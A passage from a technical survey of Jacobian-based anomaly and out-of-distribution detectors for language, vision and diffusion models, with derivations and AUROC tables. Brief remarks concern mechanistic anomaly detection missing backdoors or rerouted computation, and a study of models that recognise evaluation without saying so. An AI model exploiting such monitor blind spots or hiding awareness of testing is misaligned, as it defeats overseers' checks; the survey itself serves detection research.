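Jaca, Török and Benedek (2026), in *Chaos in reason*, avoid building this matrix by using power iteration, which finds the largest singular value from products alone:

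1. Choose a random direction v of length 1.
2. Compute u = Jv in forward mode.
3. Compute w = Jᵀu in reverse mode.
4. Rescale w to length 1 and use it as the new v.

Each round multiplies the part of v along the i-th singular direction by σ_i², so v gradually turns toward the most sensitive direction and the length of Jv approaches σ₁. Jaca and colleagues run 50 rounds, which takes 100 products however large the matrix is. If the second singular value is 0.9 times the first, the second direction's share of v shrinks relative to the first's by a factor of nearly 40,000. If it is 0.99 times the first, the factor is less than 3 and v remains a mixture of the two directions, but the estimate of σ₁ is still good because the two values are almost equal. To find the top ten singular values, one can run ten vectors together and make them perpendicular to one another after every round, which takes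 ten times as much computation.

Finite differences need no derivatives at all. The approximation

Jv ≈ (f(x + εv) − f(x)) / ε

takes one run of the network on the original input and one more for each direction, so it works even on a model that the researcher can only query, provided that it accepts slightly altered vectors and returns the activations or logits of interest. The difficulty is choosing ε. If it is too large, the network's curvature distorts the result, and if it is too small, rounding errors swamp it. Jaca and colleagues examined this in a language model with 1.5 billion parameters running in 16-bit arithmetic. In the middle layers, the change in activations grew almost exactly in proportion to the initial nudge (the fitted exponent was 0.993, where 1 means exact proportionality). For very small nudges, however, it levelled off at about 0.0005, which is the gap between neighbouring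 16-bit numbers in the range from 0.5 to 1. In 32-bit arithmetic the gap is about 8,000 times smaller.

### Which summary to keep

Neither the Frobenius norm nor the largest singular value shows how many directions matter. Besides the stable rank, researchers often use the effective rank for this purpose. Fernando and Guitchounts define it as

exp(−Σ p_i log p_i), where p_i = σ_i² / Σ_j σ_j².

The p_i are the shares of the squared norm in each singular direction. If k directions have equal shares, the effective rank is k, and if one direction has everything, it is 1. The stable rank is 1 divided by the largest share, so it doesn't depend on how the rest is distributed. Suppose one direction has half the squared norm and 500 others have 0.1% each. The stable rank is 2, but the effective rank is about 45. The effective rank can therefore reflect changes in the tail of the spectrum that leave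 the stable rank the same. However, computing it requires the whole spectrum, while the stable rank needs only power iteration and an estimate of the norm.

Every summary of singular values leaves out the directions they apply to. A layer that copies its input and a layer that rotates it by 90 degrees both have singular values that all equal 1. Rotation is common in real models. Fernando and Guitchounts found that about 98% of the eigenvalues of the average layer Jacobian come in complex pairs, which indicate a rotation combined with stretching or shrinking. A spectral detector used for mechanistic anomaly detection could therefore miss a model carrying the same information along a different internal route, because the spectrum might not change at all.

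### Estimating the norm from random vectors

The squared Frobenius norm has a cheap estimator. Draw two random vectors v and w whose entries are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, and compute the single number

wᵀJv = Σ_ij w_i J_ij v_j.

Its square is a sum of terms J_ij J_kl w_i w_k v_j v_l. The average of w_i w_k is 1 if i = k and 0 otherwise, and the same is true of v_j v_l. On average, then, only the terms with i = k and j = l survive:

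E[(wᵀJv)²] = Σ_ij J_ij² = ‖J‖_F².

So the mean of (wᵀJv)² over several draws is an unbiased estimate, whatever J is.

If v and w are Gaussian, the variance is also easy to derive. For a fixed v, wᵀJv is Gaussian with mean 0 and variance ‖Jv‖². The fourth power of such a variable averages three times the square of its variance, which here is 3‖Jv‖⁴. Writing F for the Frobenius norm and averaging over v as well gives E‖Jv‖⁴ = F⁴ + 2 tr((JᵀJ)²). Multiplying by 3 and subtracting the square of the mean, F⁴, leaves

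Var[(wᵀJv)²] = 2F⁴ + 6 tr((JᵀJ)²).

The trace is the sum of the fourth powers of the singular values. If the Jacobian has many roughly equal singular values, this sum is tiny compared with F⁴, so the variance is about 2F⁴. With 50 draws, the relative error is then √(2/50), or 20%. If the Jacobian has rank one, the trace equals F⁴, the variance is 8F⁴, and the relative error is √(8/50), or 40%.

*Out-of-Distribution Detection by Leveraging Between-Layer Transformation Smoothness* (Jelenić, Jukić and colleagues, 2023) uses 50 draws in its detector, BLOOD. The appendix mentions leaving out w and averaging ‖Jv‖² instead, which is never noisier. The variance is then 2 tr((JᵀJ)²). For a flat spectrum with 768 singular values, the error after 50 draws falls from 20% to 0.7%, and for a rank-one Jacobian it falls from 40% to 20%. Forward mode computes all of Jv anyway, so multiplying by w discards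 available information. The noise in BLOOD's scores probably blurs the difference between normal and anomalous inputs somewhat, so an exact computation might give slightly higher AUROCs than those published.

### BLOOD: smoothness between layers

BLOOD (Between Layer Out-Of-Distribution detection) scores a text by the estimated ‖J_l‖_F², either for the last transition between layers or averaged over all of them. Computing the score requires the model's weights but no training data. Jelenić and colleagues reasoned that a network learns to move smoothly from one level of abstraction to the next for the kind of text it trains on. Unfamiliar text does not fit this progression, so small changes in its representation should have larger effects on the next layer. They expected the difference to be clearest in the upper layers, because lower layers deal with general features, such as grammar, that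 most texts share.

The BLOOD experiments used two language models, RoBERTa and ELECTRA, each with 12 layers and 768 numbers per token. Both models were trained on eight text-classification tasks, and the anomalies were sentences from a varied corpus, the One Billion Word Benchmark. The table gives AUROCs, averaged over five training runs, for the last-layer version of BLOOD, maximum softmax probability (MSP) and the Mahalanobis method.

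| Task | RoBERTa: BLOOD | MSP | Mahalanobis | ELECTRA: BLOOD | MSP | Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (sentiment of film reviews) | 0.728 | 0.717 | 0.854 | 0.781 | 0.738 | 0.789 |
| Subjectivity | 0.747 | 0.746 | 0.935 | 0.774 | 0.782 | 0.816 |
| AG News (topics) | 0.620 | 0.736 | 0.826 | 0.803 | 0.768 | 0.861 |
| TREC (types of question) | 0.953 | 0.962 | 0.967 | 0.989 | 0.973 | 0.975 |
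| BigPatent | 0.895 | 0.702 | 0.974 | 0.967 | 0.786 | 0.983 |
| Amazon reviews | 0.932 | 0.891 | 0.984 | 0.917 | 0.877 | 0.955 |
| Film genres | 0.852 | 0.750 | 0.951 | 0.906 | 0.738 | 0.930 |
| 20 Newsgroups | 0.720 | 0.775 | 0.907 | 0.825 | 0.765 | 0.891 |

BLOOD beats MSP in 12 of the 16 comparisons, sometimes by a wide margin, but MSP is a weak baseline. With RoBERTa, the energy score, which uses only the logits, averages 0.834 across the eight tasks, compared with 0.806 for BLOOD. With ELECTRA, BLOOD averages 0.870, compared with 0.820 for the energy score. The Mahalanobis method beats BLOOD in all but one case, though it needs labelled training data. BLOOD is therefore most useful when a model's training data are unavailable, as is common for models downloaded from public libraries.

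BLOOD's performance depends heavily on the choice of layer. On SST-2 with RoBERTa, averaging over all layers reduces its AUROC from 0.728 to 0.506, close to chance. On AG News, the same change raises it from 0.620 to 0.775. Without examples of anomalies, a user could not tell which version to prefer.

BLOOD's advantage over MSP was greater on more complex tasks. Jelenić and colleagues measured complexity by minimum description length, roughly the amount of information needed to convey the labels to someone who already has the texts. This measure correlated with the advantage of BLOOD's all-layer version at 0.79 for RoBERTa and 0.73 for ELECTRA, though each figure comes from only eight tasks. They then simplified three of the harder tasks by keeping just two classes. BLOOD got worse in five of the six combinations of task and model, while MSP improved in all six. On BigPatent, BLOOD's AUROC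 fell from 0.895 to 0.797 with RoBERTa and from 0.967 to 0.717 with ELECTRA.

To explain this, the researchers measured how far each text's representations moved during training. With ELECTRA, a random familiar text had moved further than a random unfamiliar one 77% to nearly 100% of the time, depending on the task. With RoBERTa, the figure was 67% to 91% on the four simpler tasks. In these cases, training mostly reshapes and smooths the familiar region of the representation space, and the response elsewhere stays as sharp as it was. But with RoBERTa on the four more complex tasks, the figure was only 34% to 56%. The researchers suspect that a hard task forces larger changes across the whole network, which make the response to unfamiliar texts sharper. The gap between familiar and unfamiliar texts can thus widen because the response to familiar texts becomes smoother or because the response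 to unfamiliar texts becomes sharper, and the researchers had no theory that predicts when each happens.

This finding strengthens the doubt about backdoors, because training on the trigger may also smooth the network's response to it. The BLOOD experiments do not include a backdoored model.

The tests with subtler anomalies also bear on whether BLOOD detects unusual inputs or unusual computation. In the semantic shift test, the models were trained on half of the newsgroups, and the other half served as anomalies. BLOOD did worse than MSP, scoring 0.616 against 0.695 for RoBERTa and 0.625 against 0.632 for ELECTRA. In the background shift test, the models were trained on film reviews from SST-2, and Yelp reviews served as anomalies. BLOOD had the best scores of any method, 0.627 and 0.594, while MSP scored 0.543 and 0.430. MSP did badly because Yelp reviews are longer and contain more clues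 to their sentiment, which made the models more confident. The models were also more accurate on Yelp reviews than on film reviews. BLOOD was therefore weakly flagging inputs that look different but that the models handle well, possibly in much the same way as film reviews, so some of these detections might count as false alarms in mechanistic anomaly detection.

BLOOD seems to lack independent tests. The final version of the paper, published at a major machine-learning conference in 2024, compares BLOOD with two more methods and limits the claim to Transformers, the type of network behind most language models. The first version's claim covered deep neural networks in general.

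An informal experiment on an internet forum, *how 2 tell if ur input is out of distribution given only model weights*, assumes the opposite sign. It assumes that training gives familiar inputs more room in the representation space and squeezes unfamiliar ones together, so a small change to the input should change the activations more for a familiar image. The experiment changes an image slightly and compares the activations in the middle of the network before and after, using cosine similarity (the cosine of the angle between two vectors). The evidence was a handful of photographs, some with scribbles drawn on them. A commenter objected that a network might well change quickly in some familiar regions and slowly in others.

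The two measures differ because cosine similarity ignores changes in length, which the Frobenius norm captures. In Novak and colleagues' experiment with handwritten digits, the norm was lower near real images, which supports BLOOD's direction. But a user with a trusted set can flag unusually high and low values without assuming either direction.

### Complications in language models

The Jacobian of a language model describes how the network responds to small changes in the embeddings, the vectors that represent the tokens at the first layer, or in the activations of a later layer. A slightly altered embedding doesn't correspond to any actual word, so the Jacobian describes the network's behaviour close to a given text and is of little use for predicting how it would respond to a different one.

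Transformers also have residual connections, which means that each layer adds its result to its input instead of replacing it: h_{l+1} = h_l + g_l(h_l). The layer's Jacobian is therefore I + R, where I is the identity matrix and R is the Jacobian of the part that does the computing. Its squared norm is

‖I + R‖_F² = D + 2 tr(R) + ‖R‖_F².

Suppose D is 4,096, the trace of R is 0, and ‖R‖_F² is 1,000 for one input and 2,000 for another. The squared norms of the full Jacobians are then 5,096 and 6,096. The constant D does not affect the ranking, so it would not change the AUROC if the norms were computed exactly. But with 50 draws of v and w, the random error in the estimate of 5,096 is about 1,000, as large as the difference between the inputs. Subtracting v from each Jv gives Rv and removes this problem with almost no extra computation.

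The identity has a stronger effect on ranks and other properties of the spectrum. In Llama 3.1 8B, Fernando and Guitchounts found that the ratio of ‖R‖_F to ‖J‖_F falls from 0.963 in the early layers to 0.518 in the late ones. The late layers looked nearly symmetric, meaning that their input and output directions largely coincide. Subtracting the identity removed most of this symmetry.

Normalisation causes a different problem. Before most computations, the network rescales each token's vector x to a standard size. In the common version known as RMSNorm, the Jacobian of this step is

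(√D / ‖x‖)(I − xxᵀ/‖x‖²),

leaving aside any learned scaling. The second factor removes changes along x itself, since making x longer or shorter has no effect on the normalised vector. The first factor means that halving the length of x doubles the response to a given change and quadruples its squared norm. A detector based on the norm might therefore only be detecting short activation vectors. Anyone testing such a detector should check whether the vectors' lengths alone do as well. The effective rank, like the stable rank, doesn't have this weakness.

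Text length can also confound these measurements. Jaca and colleagues found that the largest singular value of attention's Jacobian over a whole text grows roughly as the square root of the number of tokens. If anomalous texts are longer than trusted ones, a detector built on this value could separate them by length alone.

### Studies that describe transformer Jacobians

Much of the recent work on transformer Jacobians describes how models respond to ordinary text and does not test whether the response differs on anomalies. Fernando and Guitchounts, for example, used samples from Wikipedia. They multiplied the Jacobians of all the layers in Llama 3.1 8B and found that the product had an effective rank of only 6.7 out of a possible 4,096, whereas the last layer alone had an effective rank of about 436. The effective rank for the whole network was 5.9 in Gemma 4 E4B. In OLMo 3 7B, it was about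 326 before training and about 42 afterwards, so training produces much of the reduction in rank.

If so few directions matter between the network's input and output, a detector may be able to describe the response almost completely with a handful of singular values. The estimator with v and w is less suitable because, at an effective rank of 6.7, its relative error after 50 draws is at least 24%.

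Jaca and colleagues analysed the components of their model separately. At every layer, attention and the feed-forward block, which processes each token separately, both amplified small changes in the direction to which they were most sensitive. Normalisation counteracted this, and the residual connections carried the changes forward. A small change to one token grew quickly in the first few layers, stayed about the same size in the middle layers and shrank towards the end. They repeated the component and layer analyses on a second model, with 3.8 billion parameters, and got similar results.

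They also derived a way to estimate ‖J‖_F²/D, the average squared stretch over random directions, for the feed-forward blocks without computing any derivatives. The estimate uses the sizes of the weight matrices and of certain activations, and it agreed well with the exact values except in the second and third layers. Monitoring with it could take very little computation, but they did not test it as a detector. The norm may also add little to simpler methods. The weights are the same for every input, so if the estimate is accurate, differences in this norm between inputs mostly reflect the size of the activations.

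*Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings* (Golden, 2025) computes a different kind of Jacobian. It treats the scaling in normalisation, the attention weights and the gates that control the activations as constants during differentiation. For example, for f(x) = x·x at x = 3, treating one factor as a constant gives a "detached" derivative of 3, and multiplying this by the input reproduces the output, 9. The true derivative is 6, which correctly predicts how the output changes if x changes slightly. In 32-bit arithmetic, the detached Jacobian reproduces a language model's output vector with a relative error of about one in a million.

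These detached Jacobians also have very low rank, and their main singular directions often correspond to plausible words. For the prompt "The bridge out of Marin is the", the strongest output direction in a Llama model corresponded to "most", the word the model predicted. Since the detached Jacobian describes the computation that took place rather than the response to a change, it might suit mechanistic anomaly detection. But Golden uses it for interpretation and does not test it on anomalies.

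Some researchers average Jacobians over many prompts to build a "Jacobian lens", which translates a model's internal activations into words. *U-Space* (2026), which studies uncertainty in language models, explains that a Jacobian computed on one prompt mixes the model's general structure with features of that context, and averaging isolates the general part. An anomaly detector has to find what is peculiar to one input, but the average might serve as a baseline for measuring deviations.

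*A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (2026) contains the kind of data such a comparison would require. It gives the 100 largest singular values of exact Jacobians for four language models on 96 prompts, including Wikipedia articles in six languages, Python code and database queries. The purpose was to compare individual Jacobians with their average, not to detect unfamiliar prompts.

*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) examines a language model built for studying how a model can recognise that it is being tested without saying so. The researchers used the lens to get probabilities for groups of words, including words about evaluation and deployment, and measured by AUROC how well these predicted the model's behaviour. However, they applied the same averaged Jacobian to every input, so the method detects differences in the activations and not in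 the Jacobian spectrum.

### Stable attention and correct answers

The most extensive of these recent detection tests is in *Gradient-Stable Attention Heads Signal LLM Correctness* (Ostmeier, Axelrod and colleagues, 2026). Its method, HeadEntropy, uses the Jacobian of a single small step inside the network to predict whether a language model has answered a question correctly.

An attention head assigns a relevance score to each available token and converts the scores into weights p with the softmax function. The Jacobian of this conversion is again diag(p) − ppᵀ, and its trace is

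1 − Σ p_i².

If all the weight falls on one token, the trace is 0, and small changes in the scores have no effect on the weights. If the weight is spread evenly over four tokens, the trace is 0.75. The researchers hypothesize that training stabilizes the attention patterns behind well-learned associations, so a high trace suggests that the answer relies on patterns that further training would change. HeadEntropy averages the trace over tokens and heads, and predicts an error when the average is high. Because the model already computes the attention weights, this adds less than 1% to the computation needed to run it.

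To check the hypothesis, Ostmeier and colleagues followed a small language model through five stages of its training on 1,000 trivia questions. On the questions where the model improved most, the trace fell by 0.0035 more than on those in the middle of the range, a tiny but consistent difference. On the questions where the model got worse, the trace changed as it did in the middle group.

They then tested the score on five models and five question-answering datasets, without fitting anything to labelled answers. The average AUROC was 0.736, compared with 0.685 for the next-best method of this kind and 0.646 for the model's uncertainty about its next token. AUROC ranged from 0.632 on fact-checking to 0.879 on mathematics. A different method did better on two of the five models. A classifier fitted to the traces of the individual heads averaged 0.867 on the dataset it was trained on, but it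 did no better than the plain average on other datasets.

This is decent evidence that a very simple Jacobian summary carries information about errors. It is weaker evidence for the explanation, because the trace only measures how widely attention is spread, and attention might be diffuse for other reasons, such as a question that draws on many parts of a passage. The researchers acknowledge that the trace does not measure how much a head would change in training, since that also depends on the gradient reaching it. A wrong answer also need not come from an unusual mechanism, because a model that lacks a fact may guess by the same process it uses for facts it knows.

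### Gradients with respect to the weights

Several detectors use gradients with respect to the network's weights, which are easy to confuse with input Jacobians. The input Jacobian describes how the output would change if the input changed, whereas a weight gradient describes how the output, or a loss computed from it, would change if the weights changed. For example, in the linear network f(x) = w·x, the derivative with respect to the input is w, which is the same for every input and so can't be used to detect anomalies, while the derivative with respect to the weights is x, which is different for every input.

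*On the Importance of Gradients for Detecting Distributional Shifts in the Wild* (Huang, Geng and Li, 2021) introduces GradNorm, which measures how far a classifier's probabilities are from uniform across classes, differentiates this measure with respect to the weights, and sums the absolute values of the gradient. Familiar images should give larger sums. On ImageNet, GradNorm reached an average AUROC of 0.863, against 0.827 for the energy score and 0.793 for MSP. Two of the four sets of anomalies came from Places and Textures, which have serious labelling problems.

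The last layer's weights gave the best results, and for that layer the score has a simple form. If x is the feature vector entering the last layer, p_j is the probability of class j and C is the number of classes, the score is

Σ_i |x_i| · Σ_j |p_j − 1/C|.

In this form, GradNorm is the size of the features multiplied by a measure of confidence. Despite its name, it contains no information about how the network responds to a change in the image. Whether familiar images have larger or smaller gradients than unfamiliar ones also depends on the target. Familiar images had smaller gradients when the target gave the predicted class a probability of 1 instead of giving all classes equal probabilities.

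GradPCA, from Seleznova and colleagues, uses the direction of the gradient instead of its size. In a well-trained classifier, images of the same class tend to have similar gradients. The method computes the average gradient for each class and finds the subspace that these averages span around their overall mean. For a new image, it subtracts that mean from the gradient and calculates what fraction of the remaining length lies within the subspace. A low fraction suggests an anomaly. With C classes, the main calculation involves only a C × C matrix, however many weights the network has. The method needs labelled training data and must store one very long vector per class, but it processed more than 100 ImageNet images per second. It had the highest average AUROC of the methods tested across six benchmarks.

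GradPCA has an advantage over singular values because it uses the gradient's direction. If a network used different weights to reach the same answer, the gradient could change direction without changing length. Seleznova and colleagues tested GradPCA only on unfamiliar images, so we don't know whether it detects such changes.

*From Flat Facts to Sharp Hallucinations* (2026) tries to connect the two kinds of gradient. It proposes a way to detect stubborn hallucinations, errors a model makes confidently and repeatedly. The hypothesis is that these errors depend on finely balanced weights, so a small change in the weights would disturb them more than it would disturb well-learned facts. Measuring this directly takes too much computation for a large model, so the method adds noise to the input embeddings and examines the size of the gradient.

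The justification is that a change in the input can have the same effect as a change in the weights. If noise δ shifts the vector h entering the last layer by Jδ, and W is that layer's weight matrix, then changing the weights by

ΔW = W(Jδ)hᵀ / (hᵀh)

shifts the output by the same amount, because ΔW·h = WJδ. But this matches one particular change in the weights to one particular δ at one input. It doesn't show that an input whose output is sensitive to noise will also be sensitive to changes in the weights generally, and in the network f(x) = w·x the two gradients have nothing to do with each other.

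## Response spectra of diffusion models as a test for unfamiliar images

A large singular value in a classifier's Jacobian shows that the classifier is sensitive to some small change, but not why. In an ideal diffusion model, by contrast, the Jacobian spectrum measures how uncertain the model is about the clean image behind a noisy one. Several recent detectors use this to find unfamiliar images.

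The core of a diffusion model is a denoiser, a network D that learns to remove noise from images. Training takes a clean image x and adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to get

y = x + σz,

where every entry of z has mean 0 and variance 1. It then adjusts D to make the squared difference between D(y) and x as small as possible on average. The values of σ range from barely visible noise to noise that drowns the picture. To generate a new image, the model starts from pure noise and removes it in small steps, but a detector needs only the denoiser.

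Many clean images x could have led to the same noisy image y. The average of these images, weighted by their probability given y, has the smallest expected squared error, so an ideal denoiser computes D(y) = E[x | y]. The probabilities depend on the training images, which is why a denoiser trained on faces tends to turn a very noisy picture into a face.

### Why reconstruction error can mislead

An image can be tested for unfamiliarity by adding noise to it, denoising it, and measuring how far the result is from the original, with a larger reconstruction error taken as a sign that the image is unfamiliar. This test did worse than chance when Javid and colleagues used CIFAR-10 as the familiar data and SVHN house numbers as the anomalies, with an AUROC of 0.148. With CIFAR-100 as the familiar data, the AUROC was 0.122. The denoiser had never trained on house numbers, but it usually restored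 them more accurately than everyday objects like those in its training data.

Reconstruction error depends on how hard an image is to denoise as well as on how familiar it is. For ideal denoisers, Javid and colleagues split the difference in average error between unfamiliar and familiar images into two parts:

Δ = (E_u − E_f) + M.

Here E_u is the average error of a denoiser trained and tested on the unfamiliar images, and E_f is the same for the familiar images. M is the average squared difference between the two denoisers' outputs on noisy unfamiliar images. M is never negative, because using the wrong denoiser can't help on average. But if the unfamiliar images are easy enough to denoise, E_u − E_f is negative and can outweigh M. The researchers checked this with a denoiser trained on house numbers and found that M offset only 18% to 51% of the house numbers' advantage.

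*EigenScore* overlooks this possibility. It argues that a denoiser's average error must be larger on unfamiliar images, but the proof compares two denoisers on the same images, which shows only that M is not negative.

### Miyasawa's identity

The Jacobian J(y) of the denoiser contains different information. Koichi Miyasawa published the key identity in 1961:

Cov[x | y] = σ² J(y).

The left side is the covariance matrix of the clean images that could have led to y. Its eigenvalues are the variances of those images along perpendicular directions, so a large eigenvalue means that the clean image is still very uncertain along that direction. A covariance matrix is symmetric and has no negative eigenvalues, so the eigenvalues of an ideal denoiser's Jacobian are also its singular values.

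The identity follows from Bayes' rule. The probability of a clean image x given y is proportional to p(x) exp(−‖y − x‖²/2σ²), and the gradient of its logarithm with respect to y is (x − D(y))/σ². Differentiating the weighted average D(y) therefore gives the average of x(x − D(y))ᵀ, divided by σ², and that average is the covariance. Intuitively, if a small change to the noisy image would greatly change the restoration, several clean images must fit the noisy one about equally well.

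Suppose a one-pixel image has a Gaussian clean value with mean 0 and variance 1, and adding noise with σ = 1 gives the noisy value y. The ideal denoiser halves y, so its slope is 0.5, and the variance remaining in the clean value is σ² × 0.5 = 0.5.

On familiar images, the sum of the eigenvalues of Cov[x | y] equals the squared reconstruction error on average. The two can differ widely on unfamiliar images, because the eigenvalues give the uncertainty that would be correct if the image came from the training distribution, while the reconstruction error measures how wrong the denoiser was.

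### Familiar data on two sheets

Javid and colleagues illustrate the difference with familiar data on two parallel sheets and unfamiliar data on a third sheet midway between them. Both kinds of data vary in the same way along the sheets, so only the perpendicular coordinate matters. Put the familiar sheets at −1 and 1 and the unfamiliar one at 0. If y is now the noisy perpendicular coordinate, the ideal denoiser and the remaining variance are

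D(y) = tanh(y/σ²) and v(y) = 1 − tanh²(y/σ²).

Averaging over the noise gives these values:

| Noise σ | Squared error, familiar | Squared error, unfamiliar | Remaining variance, familiar | Remaining variance, unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.07 | 0.64 | 0.07 | 0.36 |
| 1 | 0.45 | 0.39 | 0.45 | 0.61 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.17 | 0.80 | 0.83 |

With light noise, the denoiser usually returns a familiar point to the sheet it came from. It also pulls unfamiliar points onto one of the sheets, which makes their error large. Heavy noise hides which sheet a point came from, so the denoiser predicts something close to the sheets' average, 0. That happens to be where the unfamiliar data are, so their error is smaller than that of the familiar data.

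The remaining variance is still higher on average for unfamiliar points than for familiar ones, because it is largest at y = 0, where both sheets are equally plausible, and noisy unfamiliar points land near 0 more often. Javid and colleagues prove that this ordering holds at every noise level. But at σ = 2 the two averages are only 0.03 apart, and the difference approaches zero as the noise grows. A detector that keeps only the few largest eigenvalues can also miss the effect if the variance along the sheets is larger than the variance between them.

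The result depends on the unfamiliar data lying between the familiar groups. Suppose they lie at 3 instead, well beyond one of the sheets, and σ is 1. The denoiser then moves almost every point to the nearer sheet with little uncertainty. By the same formulas, the average remaining variance is only 0.05, compared with 0.45 for familiar data, while the squared error rises to about 4.1. Reconstruction error therefore detects the unfamiliar data, but the spectrum ranks them as more normal than the training data. Each measure can catch anomalies that the other misranks in this way, which is a good reason to combine them.

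### SCOPED and EigenScore

Barkley, Culbertson and Fridovich-Keil (2025), in *SCOPED*, combine a Jacobian summary with the distance that the denoiser moves a noisy image. They write their statistic in terms of the gradient of the log-density of noisy images, but for an ideal denoiser it equals

T = ‖y − D(y)‖² / (σ²(d − tr J(y))),

where d is the number of pixel values. On the denoiser's own training distribution, the numerator and denominator have the same average, so T should be close to 1. For a random Gaussian vector v, vᵀJv is an unbiased estimate of the trace, so one Jacobian-vector product is enough.

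In practice, the typical value of T depends on the model, the data and the noise level. Barkley and colleagues therefore compute T for normal images, fit a smooth density to the values, and flag images whose T is improbably high or low. They do this at a low and a moderate noise level and keep the more suspicious score. The method needs two runs of the network and two Jacobian-vector products, whereas the other diffusion methods in their comparison need between 10 and 10,000 runs. They use a single model trained on CelebA faces for every test, so the normal images are needed only to fit the density.

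SCOPED's average AUROC was 0.892 on nine pairings of datasets, compared with 0.918 for DiffPath, which follows an image through a series of noise levels. SCOPED was sensitive to its settings. With one noise level, its AUROC for CIFAR-10 against CelebA was 0.280 at step 200 of the noise schedule and 0.867 at step 300. The method multiplies T by 1 or −1, depending on the sign of the sum of the estimated gradient's entries. This raised the average at the default noise levels from 0.870 to 0.892, but lowered the AUROC for CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100 from 0.863 to about 0.47. In a later comparison by Javid and colleagues, SCOPED averaged 0.756 on twelve pairings and about 0.80 on the nine that Barkley and colleagues had used.

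EigenScore uses the largest eigenvalues directly. It adds noise to an image, finds the top three eigenvalues of Cov[x | y], and adds them up. To find them, it runs power iteration on three vectors at once and approximates each product Jv by

(D(y + cv) − D(y − cv)) / 2c

for a small c. Because an ideal denoiser's Jacobian is symmetric, the method needs no products with Jᵀ and works from the denoiser's outputs alone. It repeats the calculation for 20 random draws of noise at each of several noise levels, standardises the results using training images, and adds them together.

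The 2025 preprint of *EigenScore* gives an average AUROC of 0.869 on the same twelve pairings, about five percentage points above the best competitor. But the researchers chose the noise levels and averaging method separately for each pairing, using validation images that included anomalies. With the same settings for every pairing, the average was 0.834, and the AUROC for CIFAR-100 against CelebA fell from 0.700 to 0.448. The abstract of the version published in 2026 claims an improvement of up to 2% instead of up to 5%. Javid and colleagues list an average of 0.838 for it.

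The evidence that the spectrum is better than plain reconstruction error is stronger, since reconstruction error averaged only 0.652 at the same fixed noise levels. But DDPM-OOD, a more elaborate reconstruction method, averaged 0.817, so EigenScore's lead over the best reconstruction method is small. The leading eigenvalue alone averaged 0.840, slightly more than the top three together.

EigenScore's performance also declined at heavier noise levels. The preprint explains this with a lemma that every eigenvalue approaches σ². Javid and colleagues instead show that the covariance approaches that of the training images. The one-pixel example supports their result because the remaining variance, σ²/(1 + σ²), approaches 1 as σ grows. Both accounts predict that the signal fades, since noise that completely hides an image leaves the denoiser with the same uncertainty whatever the image was.

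### DUO, step by step

DUO, Javid and colleagues' own detector, measures the response of an intermediate layer and combines it with reconstruction error. To score an image, it does the following:

1. Add noise at three levels, with one random draw at each.
2. At each level, choose 32 random directions v of length 1. Run the denoiser on y + 0.1v and y − 0.1v, and record the activations φ at the chosen layer.
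3. Compute the response (φ(y + 0.1v) − φ(y − 0.1v))/0.2 for each direction. This approximates Jv, where J is now the Jacobian of that layer's activations.
4. Put the 32 responses into the rows of a matrix R and add up the three largest eigenvalues of RRᵀ, which are the three largest squared singular values of R.
5. Standardise the result at each noise level using 500 normal images, and take a weighted average to get the sensitivity score.
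6. Measure the reconstruction error at five noise levels, standardise it in the same way, and combine it with the sensitivity score.

The response measurements take 3 × 32 × 2 = 192 runs of the network and the reconstruction errors take 5, for 197 in total. All the response measurements at one noise level can run in parallel, unlike the rounds of power iteration, each of which depends on the one before.

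The resulting spectrum is rougher than the full Jacobian's. The images have 3,072 pixel values, so 32 random directions probe only a small part of the input space, and the three eigenvalues are not exactly the Jacobian's own. The average AUROC was the same for step sizes of 0.05, 0.1 and 0.15, but it changed with the way the spectrum was summarized. The sum of all 32 eigenvalues is, up to a constant factor, an estimate of the Jacobian's squared Frobenius norm. When Javid and colleagues used this sum instead of the top three eigenvalues, DUO's average AUROC fell from 0.897 to 0.862. This is direct evidence that the shape of the spectrum contains useful information that the norm loses.

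DUO chooses its layer without any real anomalies. It rotates the 500 normal images by 90, 180 and 270 degrees and also flips them upside down, then picks the layer whose sensitivity score best separates the altered images from the originals. From five candidate noise levels, it keeps the three at which the score varies least among normal images, relative to its average. The same altered images determine how much weight reconstruction error gets. If z_R and z_J are the standardised reconstruction and sensitivity scores, the final score is

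S = γz_R + (1 − γ)z_J.

Let Δ_R and Δ_J be the average increases in the two scores on anomalies, in standard deviations, and let ρ be their correlation on normal images. If neither score is best on its own, the weight that gives the largest separation is

γ = (Δ_R − ρΔ_J) / ((1 − ρ)(Δ_R + Δ_J)).

For CIFAR-10, the rotated and flipped images raised sensitivity by 2.63 standard deviations and reconstruction error by 0.44, and the correlation was −0.10, so the formula gives reconstruction error a weight of 0.21. The weight was 0.51 for CelebA, where the two increases were nearly equal. The rule works well if real anomalies affect the two scores in roughly the same proportion as rotations and flips do, which nobody can check in advance.

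Javid and colleagues use the two-sheet example to show how the final output can lose a signal that an intermediate layer keeps. They flatten the ideal denoiser's output around the midpoint. When the sheets are well separated relative to the noise, this barely increases the error on familiar data, because few familiar points land there. But it removes the output's sensitivity where unfamiliar points are common. In the trained networks, images of house numbers raised the sensitivity of the best intermediate layers above its normal level, while the output's sensitivity stayed about normal or fell.

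### Results with and without reconstruction error

The next table gives AUROCs from Javid and colleagues' experiments, each based on 500 familiar and 500 unfamiliar images. The first dataset in each pairing is the familiar one.

| Familiar / unfamiliar | EigenScore | DUO: sensitivity only | DUO: reconstruction only | DUO: combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA / CIFAR-10 | 0.965 | 0.991 | 0.996 | 1.000 |
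| CelebA / CIFAR-100 | 0.944 | 0.978 | 0.993 | 1.000 |
| CelebA / SVHN | 0.888 | 0.997 | 0.558 | 1.000 |
| CIFAR-10 / CIFAR-100 | 0.880 | 0.861 | 0.601 | 0.876 |
| CIFAR-10 / SVHN | 0.810 | 0.988 | 0.148 | 0.986 |
| CIFAR-10 / CelebA | 0.873 | 0.800 | 0.827 | 0.872 |
| CIFAR-100 / CIFAR-10 | 0.642 | 0.633 | 0.524 | 0.657 |
| CIFAR-100 / CelebA | 0.427 | 0.501 | 0.697 | 0.544 |
| CIFAR-100 / SVHN | 0.661 | 0.899 | 0.122 | 0.839 |
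| SVHN / CIFAR-10 | 0.992 | 0.861 | 0.993 | 0.995 |
| SVHN / CIFAR-100 | 0.982 | 0.866 | 0.994 | 0.994 |
| SVHN / CelebA | 0.994 | 0.900 | 1.000 | 0.996 |
| Average | 0.838 | 0.856 | 0.704 | 0.897 |

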